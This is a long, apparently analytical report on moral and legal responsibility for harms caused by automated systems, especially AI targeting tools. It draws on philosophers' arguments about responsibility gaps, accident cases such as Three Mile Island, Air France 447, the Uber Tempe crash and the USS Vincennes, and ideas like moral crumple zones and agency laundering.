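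Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels. When a weapon operates within that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors remain responsible. This corrects Sparrow's habit of considering each candidate for blame separately, because the designer might answer for a hidden flaw and the commander for using the weapon near a town. But it brings back the problem of many hands, since a list of everyone above the weapon does not show what each of them did wrong.

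Lauwaert goes further and denies that responsibility requires control at all. In one of his examples, about the duties that come with a role, a scientist carrying toxic substances falls because a fly gets in their eye, and many people become ill. The scientist could not control the fall but is still responsible, because it was their duty to keep the laboratory windows closed. But the scientist could control whether the windows were closed. The example therefore shows that people can be responsible without controlling the final event, but it doesn't show that they can be to blame when they controlled nothing that led to it. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for what a weapon does because they decided to deploy it, even though the weapon later selected the target.

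### Whether a machine could deserve punishment

The essay in The Gradient disputes the claim that machines cannot take the blame. It argues that a useful military robot would have to recognise moral criticism and change its behaviour in response, which the essay calls "machine guilt". Such a robot could deserve blame within the kind of work it was built for, even if it felt no pain. Destroying or disabling it could express condemnation and teach other robots, and people give similar reasons for punishing humans.

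Even according to the essay, such robots are a long way off, so this reply cannot help anyone judge a strike today. It could also help an institution avoid blame. An air force could publicly destroy an aircraft, announce that it had punished the culprit, and leave the officers who sent it in their posts. Even if a machine could deserve blame, those officers would still be accountable for deploying it.

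### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept that neither the designer nor the machine can take the blame, and that it would be unfair to just assign it to the commander. They propose that before anyone deploys the weapons, a president or general who knows the weapons may behave unpredictably must freely and publicly agree to take the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. They call this a "blank check" because the person agrees without knowing how much blame will follow. A ship's captain accepts similar responsibility on behalf of the crew. If nobody will agree, they argue, the military should not use the weapons.

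Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal works like scapegoating, but argue that consent makes it fair. They also consider the cynical objection that a new signatory would replace each disgraced one while the killing continued. They answer that fewer people would be willing to sign after repeated disasters.

The blank check ensures that someone must answer, but that person may not deserve blame, a point the Gradient's essay makes against a different philosopher, Stephen Kershnar. A general who signs without asking for test results is reckless and deserves blame for signing. But a general who studies the tests, limits the weapon's use and is then surprised by a new kind of failure has done nothing wrong, despite having agreed to answer for it. Nyholm and Lang describe this position more precisely in a proposal for opaque medical AI, under which the people involved voluntarily take on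 some responsibility for things they are not, strictly speaking, blameworthy for.

A signatory with no real say over the weapons would be responsible in name only. The proposal is useful only if the signatory can stop the deployment and the signature does not excuse anyone else's negligence.

### Four gaps instead of one

The debate so far has mostly been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this focus is too narrow and that AI can open four gaps in responsibility. This report adds the examples from the workshop strike to their account.

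| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the workshop strike |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The software fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to one another | Neither the analyst nor the major can say why the site scored 87 |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their conduct to a body such as a court or parliament | The company refuses to tell an inquiry how the score works |
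| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | The developers think only about speed, or analysts know their duty but give in to pressure for targets |

These gaps can arise without machine learning. A government that buys its software from private companies may no longer be able to explain its own decisions, even when the program is simple.

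Separating the gaps matters because closing one can leave another open. A compensation scheme that doesn't require proof of fault might pay the families of the nine people killed at the workshop without telling them why the bomb fell. Software that explained its scores would help the major, but not if the air force kept the explanation secret. The American military cannot say whether the al-Rawi strike was one of those linked to AI, and that is a failure of public accountability even if no individual deserves blame.

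The active responsibility gap differs from the others because people can find it before anyone dies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of military staff who know they must use an AI weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or the ability to resist their superiors. An inspector who finds this has a reason to stop the weapon's use. Commanders who read the findings and keep using it can no longer claim that a later death was unforeseeable.

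### Approving a decision that is not one's own

Sparrow notes that a version of his problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may rely on a computer that labels other aircraft as friend or foe, and it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible if a label is wrong. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) finds that decision-support systems can create a responsibility gap even when the machine makes no error.

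Zeiser is concerned with *attributability*, which means that a decision expresses the values of the person who makes it. In his example, a recruiter called Susan uses software to rank job applicants. She cannot tell how it weighs experience against education, or how much an applicant's commitment to diversity counts. If she follows its ranking, the choice partly reflects values that she never examined or endorsed, so it is less her own. This would be so even if the software's weightings happened to match her values, because she would not know that they did.

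Software that only describes the world can have the same effect, because its makers must decide what to measure and which errors matter most. One major approved an attack without ever having seen the workshop's threshold of 80, so the attack rested partly on someone else's trade-off between wrong targets and missed ones.

This does not excuse the major. Zeiser distinguishes owning a decision from being to blame for it, and argues that someone who negligently relies on an opaque system can deserve blame even if they cannot explain the result. The blank check likewise settles who takes the blame without making the decision that person's own.

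Officers already apply other people's values when, for instance, they follow a superior's limit on civilian deaths. Zeiser accepts that some of this is unavoidable and that ownership is a matter of degree. But the superior can defend that limit, whereas the values in a trained model may have no author who can defend them. Zeiser describes a neural network that recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting what doctors would choose. A targeting tool trained the same way on past approvals would repeat whatever risks to civilians earlier officers had accepted, including those who approved files in a hurry, and possibly nobody would ever have decided that this mixture of judgements was right.

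Zeiser suggests letting users inspect and endorse a system's values, or adjust them. An investigator can check whether this happened by asking the approver what trade-off the score contained and whether they would defend it. If the approver cannot say, the next person to ask is whoever chose the settings.

### Real gaps and believable ones

In a real responsibility gap, even a full investigation would find nobody at fault. But an institution can avoid blame if judges, legislators, reporters or voters merely find such a gap believable, and that belief may last only until someone examines the evidence. Conversely, if people refuse to believe in a real gap, they may punish an officer for something nobody could have prevented, which is the injustice Sparrow feared.

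Sparrow argued against using autonomous weapons in war because someone must be responsible for the deaths, and he claimed that no human is responsible for the machine's choice. A force that already uses these weapons can repeat that claim and ignore the requirement that someone be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens saw this danger, and wrote that such robots would "allow humans plausible denial for their actions".

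An institution that claims no one is to blame may be right, even if the claim is convenient, but it should have to support it. Investigators can ask which tests the force ran, which failures it already knew about, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. A force that ran no tests cannot show that tests would have missed the fault. If the force has lost its records, investigators may be unable to identify who was to blame, even if someone was.

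Philosophers who deny the responsibility gap also still have to show who is to blame in a particular case. Simpson and Müller say that blame for nearly autonomous weapons will usually fall on senior officers and politicians, and Schulzke points to creators and superiors, but neither answer identifies a specific person. A government can agree that humans always remain responsible without ever saying which human. Evidence can support or refute a claim that specifies a person, a decision and a failure, such as the claim that the general is to blame for demanding eighty targets a week without asking how often the tool was wrong.

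## Recognising blame pushed onto the nearest operator

An accusation can specify a person, a decision and a failure, and still be aimed at the wrong person. After an accident involving an automated system, the easiest person to accuse is whoever last touched the controls. In the workshop strike, that is the major, who approved the attack. Before accepting the accusation, an investigator should ask how the major came to be blamed.

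### How a moral crumple zone forms

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, by absorbing the impact. When the system fails, people blame the operator, who had only limited control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation.

This happens because operators now share control with computers and engineers but still carry the same responsibility. In a modern airliner, computers do most of the flying, and engineers decide long before take-off how those computers will respond to a fault. But a US federal regulation, unchanged for decades, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it.

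Certification also pushes blame onto the nearest operator. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the plane crashes because the handover went badly, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can officially have failed.

Handovers from machine to person often go badly. Elish cites decades of research showing that people pay less attention and lose their skills when a machine does most of the work. They then have to take over suddenly in situations the machine could not handle. Engineers and regulators thus trust the machine more than the person except in an emergency, when they trust the person more.

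A crumple zone differs somewhat from a scapegoat because rules, equipment and news reports can together direct blame at the operator without anyone intending it. The phrase "human error" contributes to this, since it usually means an error by the operator, although designers and managers also make errors. Elish is not arguing against automation, which has made flying much safer.

### Three Mile Island

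On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed. But the valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the water because workers had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier.

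The operators knew something was wrong but not what. In Elish's account, nothing in the control room showed that the valve was closed, and no gauge directly measured the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A later Associated Press story began with operators who had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end. The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems and recommended designing controls around the people who use them. But it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

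That phrase leaves open who failed. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Most readers of the headlines would have thought of the people in the control room.

In a 1999 documentary, a journalist was still saying that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. That may be true, but the operators would probably have left the pumps on if a gauge had shown them how little water there was.

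### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

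Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the pilots raised it. Elish thinks the crew should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but two features of the aircraft made this harder. A pilot could not feel what the other was doing with the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back and neither realised it. The stall warning was also misleading. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

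French accident investigators reported in 2012 that the crash had several causes, including the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. CNN's story described their "total loss of cognitive control" and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem. The company had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

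### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver, was behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

Vasquez could watch the road and brake, but had no control over how the software interpreted what was ahead, and the software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped the car in time, according to Elish, but they were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

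News channels repeatedly showed a video of Vasquez looking down just before impact. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the driver were possible. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, did not publicly describe the software failures until two months after the crash.

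Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The local television station ABC15 reported that the offence would become a misdemeanor if Vasquez met the terms of probation.

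Vasquez was partly to blame. Authorities said the driver had been streaming a show on a phone, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*. The NTSB identified the failure to monitor the road as the main cause, the car website Motor Authority reported. Either an attentive driver or working automatic brakes might have saved Herzberg, so both failures help explain the death, but only the driver's led to a conviction. Uber also had reason to expect that someone watching a car drive itself would lose concentration. Google had already redirected its own self-driving programme because it could not solve this problem.

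### Therac-25 and the conditions for the effect

Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer or the machine instead of the operator. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly entered a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not. The technician could then give the patient another dose. Although the technicians were the last people to act, patients and families sued the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline attributed the error to a "Computer Mistake".

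Elish gives three reasons for the difference. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was that patients felt pain. The machine also did not do what its designers intended. She therefore expects crumple zones to form soon after a publicised accident, around an operator who seemed able to act, when the system worked as designed.

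| Case | Public blame came before a full inquiry | Operator seemed able to act | System worked as designed | Who took the early blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | Largely, though a valve jammed | The operators |
| Air France 447 | No, the coverage Elish quotes followed the official report | Yes | Yes, once the sensors had frozen | The pilots |
| Uber | Yes | Yes | No, the software misidentified a pedestrian | The safety driver |
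| Therac-25 | No | No | No | The manufacturer |

Elish's cases fit these conditions unevenly. The CNN story about Air France 447 appeared three years after the crash, so operators can be blamed without an early rush to judgement. Uber's software failed badly, but the driver still took the blame. Of the conditions, only the operator's apparent ability to act distinguishes all three crumple zones from the Therac-25 case. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matters for targeting. A procedure that requires human approval makes the approver look able to prevent every wrongful strike, whether or not they had what they needed to make a real decision.

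### Verdicts against manufacturers

Blame placed on an operator can still shift later. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a French court acquitted both Airbus and the airline in 2023, finding some acts of "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 an appeals court reversed that decision and convicted both of involuntary manslaughter.

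The defence had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash and broke the chain of causes leading back to Airbus. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) found that the evidence did not support this argument. According to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*, the judges found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines properly, and that Air France had failed to train and inform its crews.

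The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". The convictions did not depend on this, because the companies could be guilty of leaving the pilots unprepared even if the pilots made mistakes, as the court accepted they may have. The ruling applied only to the companies. Each received the maximum fine of €225,000, and together the fines come to just under €2,000 for each person killed. The father of one Brazilian victim was outraged that no executive had to answer. Both companies said they would appeal.

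A Florida jury divided responsibility more evenly. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025).

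In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the result as a warning that juries may not accept a strategy of blaming the driver. Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

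The case is still on appeal. In November 2026 Tesla asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, rather than a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side says McGee was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

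The jury's percentages had to add up to 100 because they divided the damages, so they do not measure how much moral blame McGee or Tesla deserves. In both cases, the manufacturer received blame only after years of litigation, in front of people who did not work for the company.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Military inquiries usually lack that independence. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

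The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and displays to track many targets at once. Aegis recorded its data, so investigators could compare its measurements with the crew's reports. Their findings are in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
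|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, above 12,000 feet when Rogers fired | Descending, and at 7,800 feet according to the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots, according to the same report |
| Identification signal | A general code that any aircraft can send | A code associated with Iranian F-14s |

The false identification probably began with the equipment used to query aircraft transponders. An operator set it to a particular distance and had to adjust it by hand as the aircraft moved. For almost 90 seconds it stayed set to the area around the airport while the airliner flew away. Investigators thought it might have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground.

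Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Meanwhile, he was also directing the fight against the gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, so he relied on what his officers told him. One officer called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

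The officer advising him on air defence had better information available. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at that officer's console would have shown that the plane was climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. This shows that a crew could interpret the situation correctly, but the Sides was not exchanging fire with gunboats at the time.

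The investigating team, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, called the performance of Aegis "excellent" and concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The team suggested that stress had led the crew to distort what they saw to fit the attack they expected. Yet it found nobody in the Navy negligent or culpable. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the team had recommended a letter of censure for the air-defence officer, but that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against any discipline.

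In the Vincennes case, the explanation of "human error" therefore protected the machine from blame without holding anyone accountable for the error. In Elish's cases, operators' errors were also used to explain the accidents, but the operators took the blame.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, placed the main responsibility on Iran. Fogarty's team had said only that Iran must share the responsibility because it let an airliner fly near a battle. Crowe also called the aircraft's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the ship's warnings "significantly negligent". But Fogarty's team had noted that pilots are busy during take-off and must talk to air traffic controllers, and that the Navy's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* objected that Iran could have kept the plane away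 only if its naval forces and civilian airline could exchange information extremely quickly, and that nobody had produced evidence that they could.

Elish describes something similar in tests of Google's self-driving cars. Other drivers often rear-ended the cars and were blamed for it, although the cars may have been driving in ways that people did not expect. The nearest human can thus be someone outside the system. In the Vincennes case, part of the blame fell on the pilots the crew had killed, rather than on the crew.

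### What "functioned as designed" leaves out

The recorded data support the Navy's claim that the radar worked, but they do not show that Aegis was well designed for this job. Fogarty's team noted that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that in the Gulf altitude was one of the best signs that a plane was not hostile. The ship's most prominent displays did not show altitude. The team recommended considering an option to show it on the large screens, and looking for a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft.

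Some people suspected that the Navy blamed the crew to save the system. A congressional aide told Time magazine that "the Navy has to protect the Aegis" because the carrier groups depended on it. The motive is plausible, but the suspicion was speculation, and the crew had made real mistakes. Soon after the attack, Crowe had used Aegis to support the crew's account, telling the public that it had tracked the aircraft descending. When the recordings contradicted this, the explanation became that people had misread the system's data.

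Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Crist thought the report that the plane was descending "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, and added that without the F-14 label the plane would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, an inquiry should look beyond the crew to the assumption that an unidentified aircraft was an enemy. Crist ordered a correction to regional guidance that required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". He did not treat the guidance as a fault for which its writers should answer.

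During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Patriot system wrongly classified the Tornado as an incoming missile and its operators accepted the classification, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data. Anyone who blames a Patriot crew for trusting the system should also ask who trained them to trust it. But the Vincennes, which used Aegis, complicates Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's comparison of Patriot with Aegis, because closer human control did not prevent a disaster there.

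### Limits of the concept

Elish chose well-known accidents that illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how often crumple zones form. A researcher could estimate this by taking every serious accident involving one kind of automation over ten years and comparing whom the first news reports blamed with what the final inquiries found. If the early reports named the operator much more often than the inquiries did, that would be evidence of a general tendency.

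Elish writes about how people perceive blame, especially in the United States, not about legal liability. The French convictions and the Tesla verdict show that courts can reach a different conclusion from the headlines. But perceptions can still affect legal outcomes. Elish points out that people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

The crumple zone concept can also be used to excuse an operator who is at fault. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a driver in Texas who pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. Calling that driver a crumple zone would shift blame onto the technology for something the driver did. Even in a badly designed system, an operator can be careless in ways the design does not explain.

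An investigator can guard against both mistakes by judging the operator's conduct separately from the job the institution gave them. If the major ignored a clear warning on the screen, the major is at fault, however unreasonable the general's quota was. If the screen left out what the building was for, as the Vincennes's large displays left out altitude, the investigator should find out who designed the screen and who accepted it.

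The repairs an institution makes after an accident can help show whether it has pushed blame onto the nearest operator. If the air force publicly blames the major but quietly adds building use to the approval screen, its engineers probably thought the screen had contributed. The change gives investigators grounds to ask for the engineers' reports and to check whether anyone had requested the same change before the strike. It does not prove that the old screen was negligently designed, since people often improve equipment that was reasonable when they built it.

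## Recognising when the machine shields the institution

After the workshop strike, the air force could blame the software instead of the major. A spokesperson might say that the targeting system misidentified the building and that engineers are fixing the fault. Both statements could be true, but the general who demanded eighty targets a week would not have answered any questions. An investigator has to work out whether such a statement explains the deaths or only deflects questions about the institution's own choices.

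### Blaming the computer

Blaming the computer is one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues describe it as shifting blame to computer systems as if they were moral actors. The excuse is persuasive because the software usually did help cause the harm, sometimes more directly than any person did. But establishing that a computer made an error does not establish who deployed it or who should have caught the mistake.

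The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum raised this problem during the Vietnam War, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He was worried about the target-selection systems used in Vietnam and the war games run in the Pentagon. Teams of programmers had patched such systems together over many years, and most had moved on by the time anyone used them. Nobody then knew all the rules behind a decision, and any large change was likely to stop the system working. Weizenbaum contrasted these systems with Mathlab, a program built on explicit mathematics. Unless Mathlab contained a programming error, a user who rejected its answer was disagreeing with a theory they could examine, whereas an official who doubted a recommended target had no such theory.

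Weizenbaum concluded that policy makers had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand, while believing they still made those decisions themselves. "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says,'" he wrote. A later article, *The Limits of Computation*, reads the line as a warning about how hard it is to contest a computer's decision. That reading makes sense, because Weizenbaum can hardly have thought the officials were innocent when he accused them of abdicating their responsibility.

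He went further in the preface to his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, part of which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted, arguing that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the book separates deciding, a calculation that can be programmed, from choosing, which requires judgement. In the workshop strike, the software decided in this sense that 87 was higher than 80. Setting the threshold at 80 was a choice, because it meant weighing the people inside wrongly listed buildings against the weapons stores that a higher threshold would miss. Blaming the computer draws attention to the calculation instead of that choice.

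In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) replied that competent managers understand the basis of a program and can override it. This is easier with a program that follows written rules than with one that has learned from thousands of examples. But even if Buchanan was right, the reply does not help an official who blames the computer, because by this standard a manager who follows a program without understanding it is not competent. The people who appointed that manager must also account for their decision.

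### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe more exactly how an institution can hide its part in a decision. They call this *agency laundering*, by analogy with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business. Someone launders agency by mixing their own decision with the workings of a committee, a procedure or a machine, so that others do not ask them to justify it.

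Their main example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject but fears angering the people who teach it. The chair could abolish it alone, but instead gives the decision to a committee that is certain to vote for abolition, and tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. The table lists the definition's five conditions and applies them to a version of the workshop strike in which the air force blames its software.

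| Condition | The department chair | The air force |
|---|---|---|
| Is responsible for the matter | Controls the curriculum | Controls what it bombs |
| Gives something else a part in causing the outcome | Appoints a committee | Installs software that lists sites |
| Credits it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability | Implies that the committee will weigh the evidence fairly | Calls the software objective and accurate |
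| Obscures its own part as a result | Lets the committee appear to have decided | Says "the system identified the site" and omits the threshold and the quota |
| Therefore fails to account for what happened | Explains only why there was a committee | Never explains why one image was enough |

Delegating a decision is not always laundering. Rubel and colleagues imagine a second chair who also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but who appoints the committee out of a real commitment to democratic government in the department. This chair has to explain only the appointment. The two chairs do almost the same thing for different reasons, so an investigator may need private messages or minutes to tell them apart.

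An institution can launder its agency without breaking any other duty. Even if the air force had tested its software well and chosen a defensible threshold, it would still owe the families an explanation of those choices, and "the system identified the site" would not explain them. A force that openly announced a reckless threshold would not be laundering its agency, although its policy would be worse.

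The ride-hailing company Uber used its app to remind drivers how close they were to their earnings goals, which nudged them to keep working. The company admitted this purpose, so Rubel and colleagues find no laundering. The app also told drivers when to expect "surge" prices. Drivers who responded added to the supply of cars, which made the higher price less likely, and some arrived to find it gone. Uber had defined the surge periods and used its predictions to attract the drivers, yet its chief executive at the time said that the market set the price.

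The same excuse is easy to make about targeting software, because a score looks like a measurement of the world. The workshop's score of 87 depended partly on decisions about which buildings to compare it with and how much a visit at night should count, even though it appeared to be a fact about the building.

Wisconsin's supreme court found a way to limit laundering. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting, in the maximum range after seeing a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had also relied on independent factors, but it barred judges from using such scores to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required warnings about the program's limits. A judge who must give independent reasons cannot attribute the sentence to the score alone. But Rubel and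 colleagues concede that the judge might have invented those reasons to fit the score. A major who had to justify each attack in writing could likewise invent reasons to fit a machine's recommendation.

### Accountability sinks and blame avoidance

An institution can also escape questions without misleading anyone. In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies describes *accountability sinks*, arrangements that hand decisions to a rule book or system and cut the link between the people affected and anyone who could change the result. In one example, airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport killed 440 ground squirrels in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy, and whoever wrote it had probably never considered a shipment of live squirrels.

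The Houston school district built something similar when it used a company's software to rate its teachers. Rubel and colleagues report that in each of the first three years, the district removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores because the company kept its method secret. The district also refused to correct mistakes, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and might alter other teachers' ratings. Rubel and colleagues classify this as agency laundering, and say that a district court agreed with the teachers that it violated their right to due process. It was also a sink, because teachers with valid complaints could not get their scores corrected.

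After the workshop strike, a claims office might accept a letter from the families and even pay them, but have no power to question the threshold. The officer who set the threshold might never see the letter. Even if everyone were honest about this, the deaths would not affect how the air force chose its next targets.

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood explains that people blame officials when they see a harm as avoidable and think the officials were responsible for it. Officials practise *blame avoidance* when they try to change how people see the harm, arrange for someone else to hold formal responsibility, or adopt procedures that are hard to criticise. A general could use targeting software in all these ways, by calling a death a technical fault, giving a contractor control of how targets are scored, and choosing a tool that allied forces already use.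 The wish to avoid blame does not always do damage, since it may also lead an official to insist on a proper check.

Officials obscured responsibility for lethal operations long before they had machine learning. In 1969 and 1970, American B-52s dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs on suspected North Vietnamese sanctuaries in Cambodia, in 3,630 missions that the government concealed with false records. When the Senate investigated in 1973, a senator asked General Creighton Abrams, the former commander of American operations in Vietnam, who had ordered the falsification. "I just do not know," he replied, according to The Nation.

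Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, insisted for three weeks that he had never ordered anyone to falsify documents. The committee then released a secret 1969 memorandum with his initials on it, as TIME's *The World* reported. The memorandum recommended bombing other targets in South Vietnam and Laos at the same time to provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries". Laird still claimed that he had approved only a special reporting procedure, but he could no longer deny knowing about it, so the argument was now over what to call it.

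| Mechanism | What the institution does | What outsiders see | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency laundering | Presents its own choice as the software's finding | A technical result with no policy behind it | The settings, and the reasons staff gave for them at the time |
| Accountability sink | Lets a system settle cases that nobody has the power to reopen | Staff who may sympathise but cannot change anything | The path of a real complaint and the point where it stopped |
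| Blame avoidance | Arranges duties, procedures or wording so that criticism falls elsewhere | What looks like routine delegation | Documents in which officials discuss how to escape criticism |

These mechanisms often occur together, but each needs a different remedy. In the workshop case, publishing the threshold would end the laundering, but the families would still have nobody who could change it. Giving an outside body the power to suspend the software would close the sink. Both steps would make it harder for a general to act on a wish to avoid blame, though neither would remove the wish.

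### When the excuse works

An institution that blames a machine is most likely to be believed when the machine is opaque. Weizenbaum recalled that his father used to end arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. Few people can do this with a trained model, and nobody outside an armed force can do it with a model the force keeps secret.

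An institution can also deflect blame more easily if its software seems to choose for itself. When a bomb falls short because of a broken fin, people tend to ask who built or maintained it. But when software is said to "select" or "recommend" a building, it sounds like another officer, and people may stop looking for the officers who configured it.

The story must also be consistent with the available records. Laird's denial lasted until the committee released a page with his initials on it, but Abrams could keep saying he did not know because investigators had no such page to show him. In the workshop case, an email from the general asking for a lower threshold would weaken the excuse more than a long technical report on the software would.

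Whether an institution can excuse itself by blaming a machine depends partly on how much its audience trusts machines. Weizenbaum thought that most of the harm computers could do came from the properties people attribute to them. People who distrust targeting software will blame the air force for using it, while people who think it infallible will not believe that it made a mistake. The excuse works best on people who consider the software generally reliable and the failure a freak event. Experiments could test whether such people blame commanders less.

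### How Air Canada's defence failed

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and another page on the website gave the correct policy. When he claimed the discount after his trip, the airline refused.

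Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

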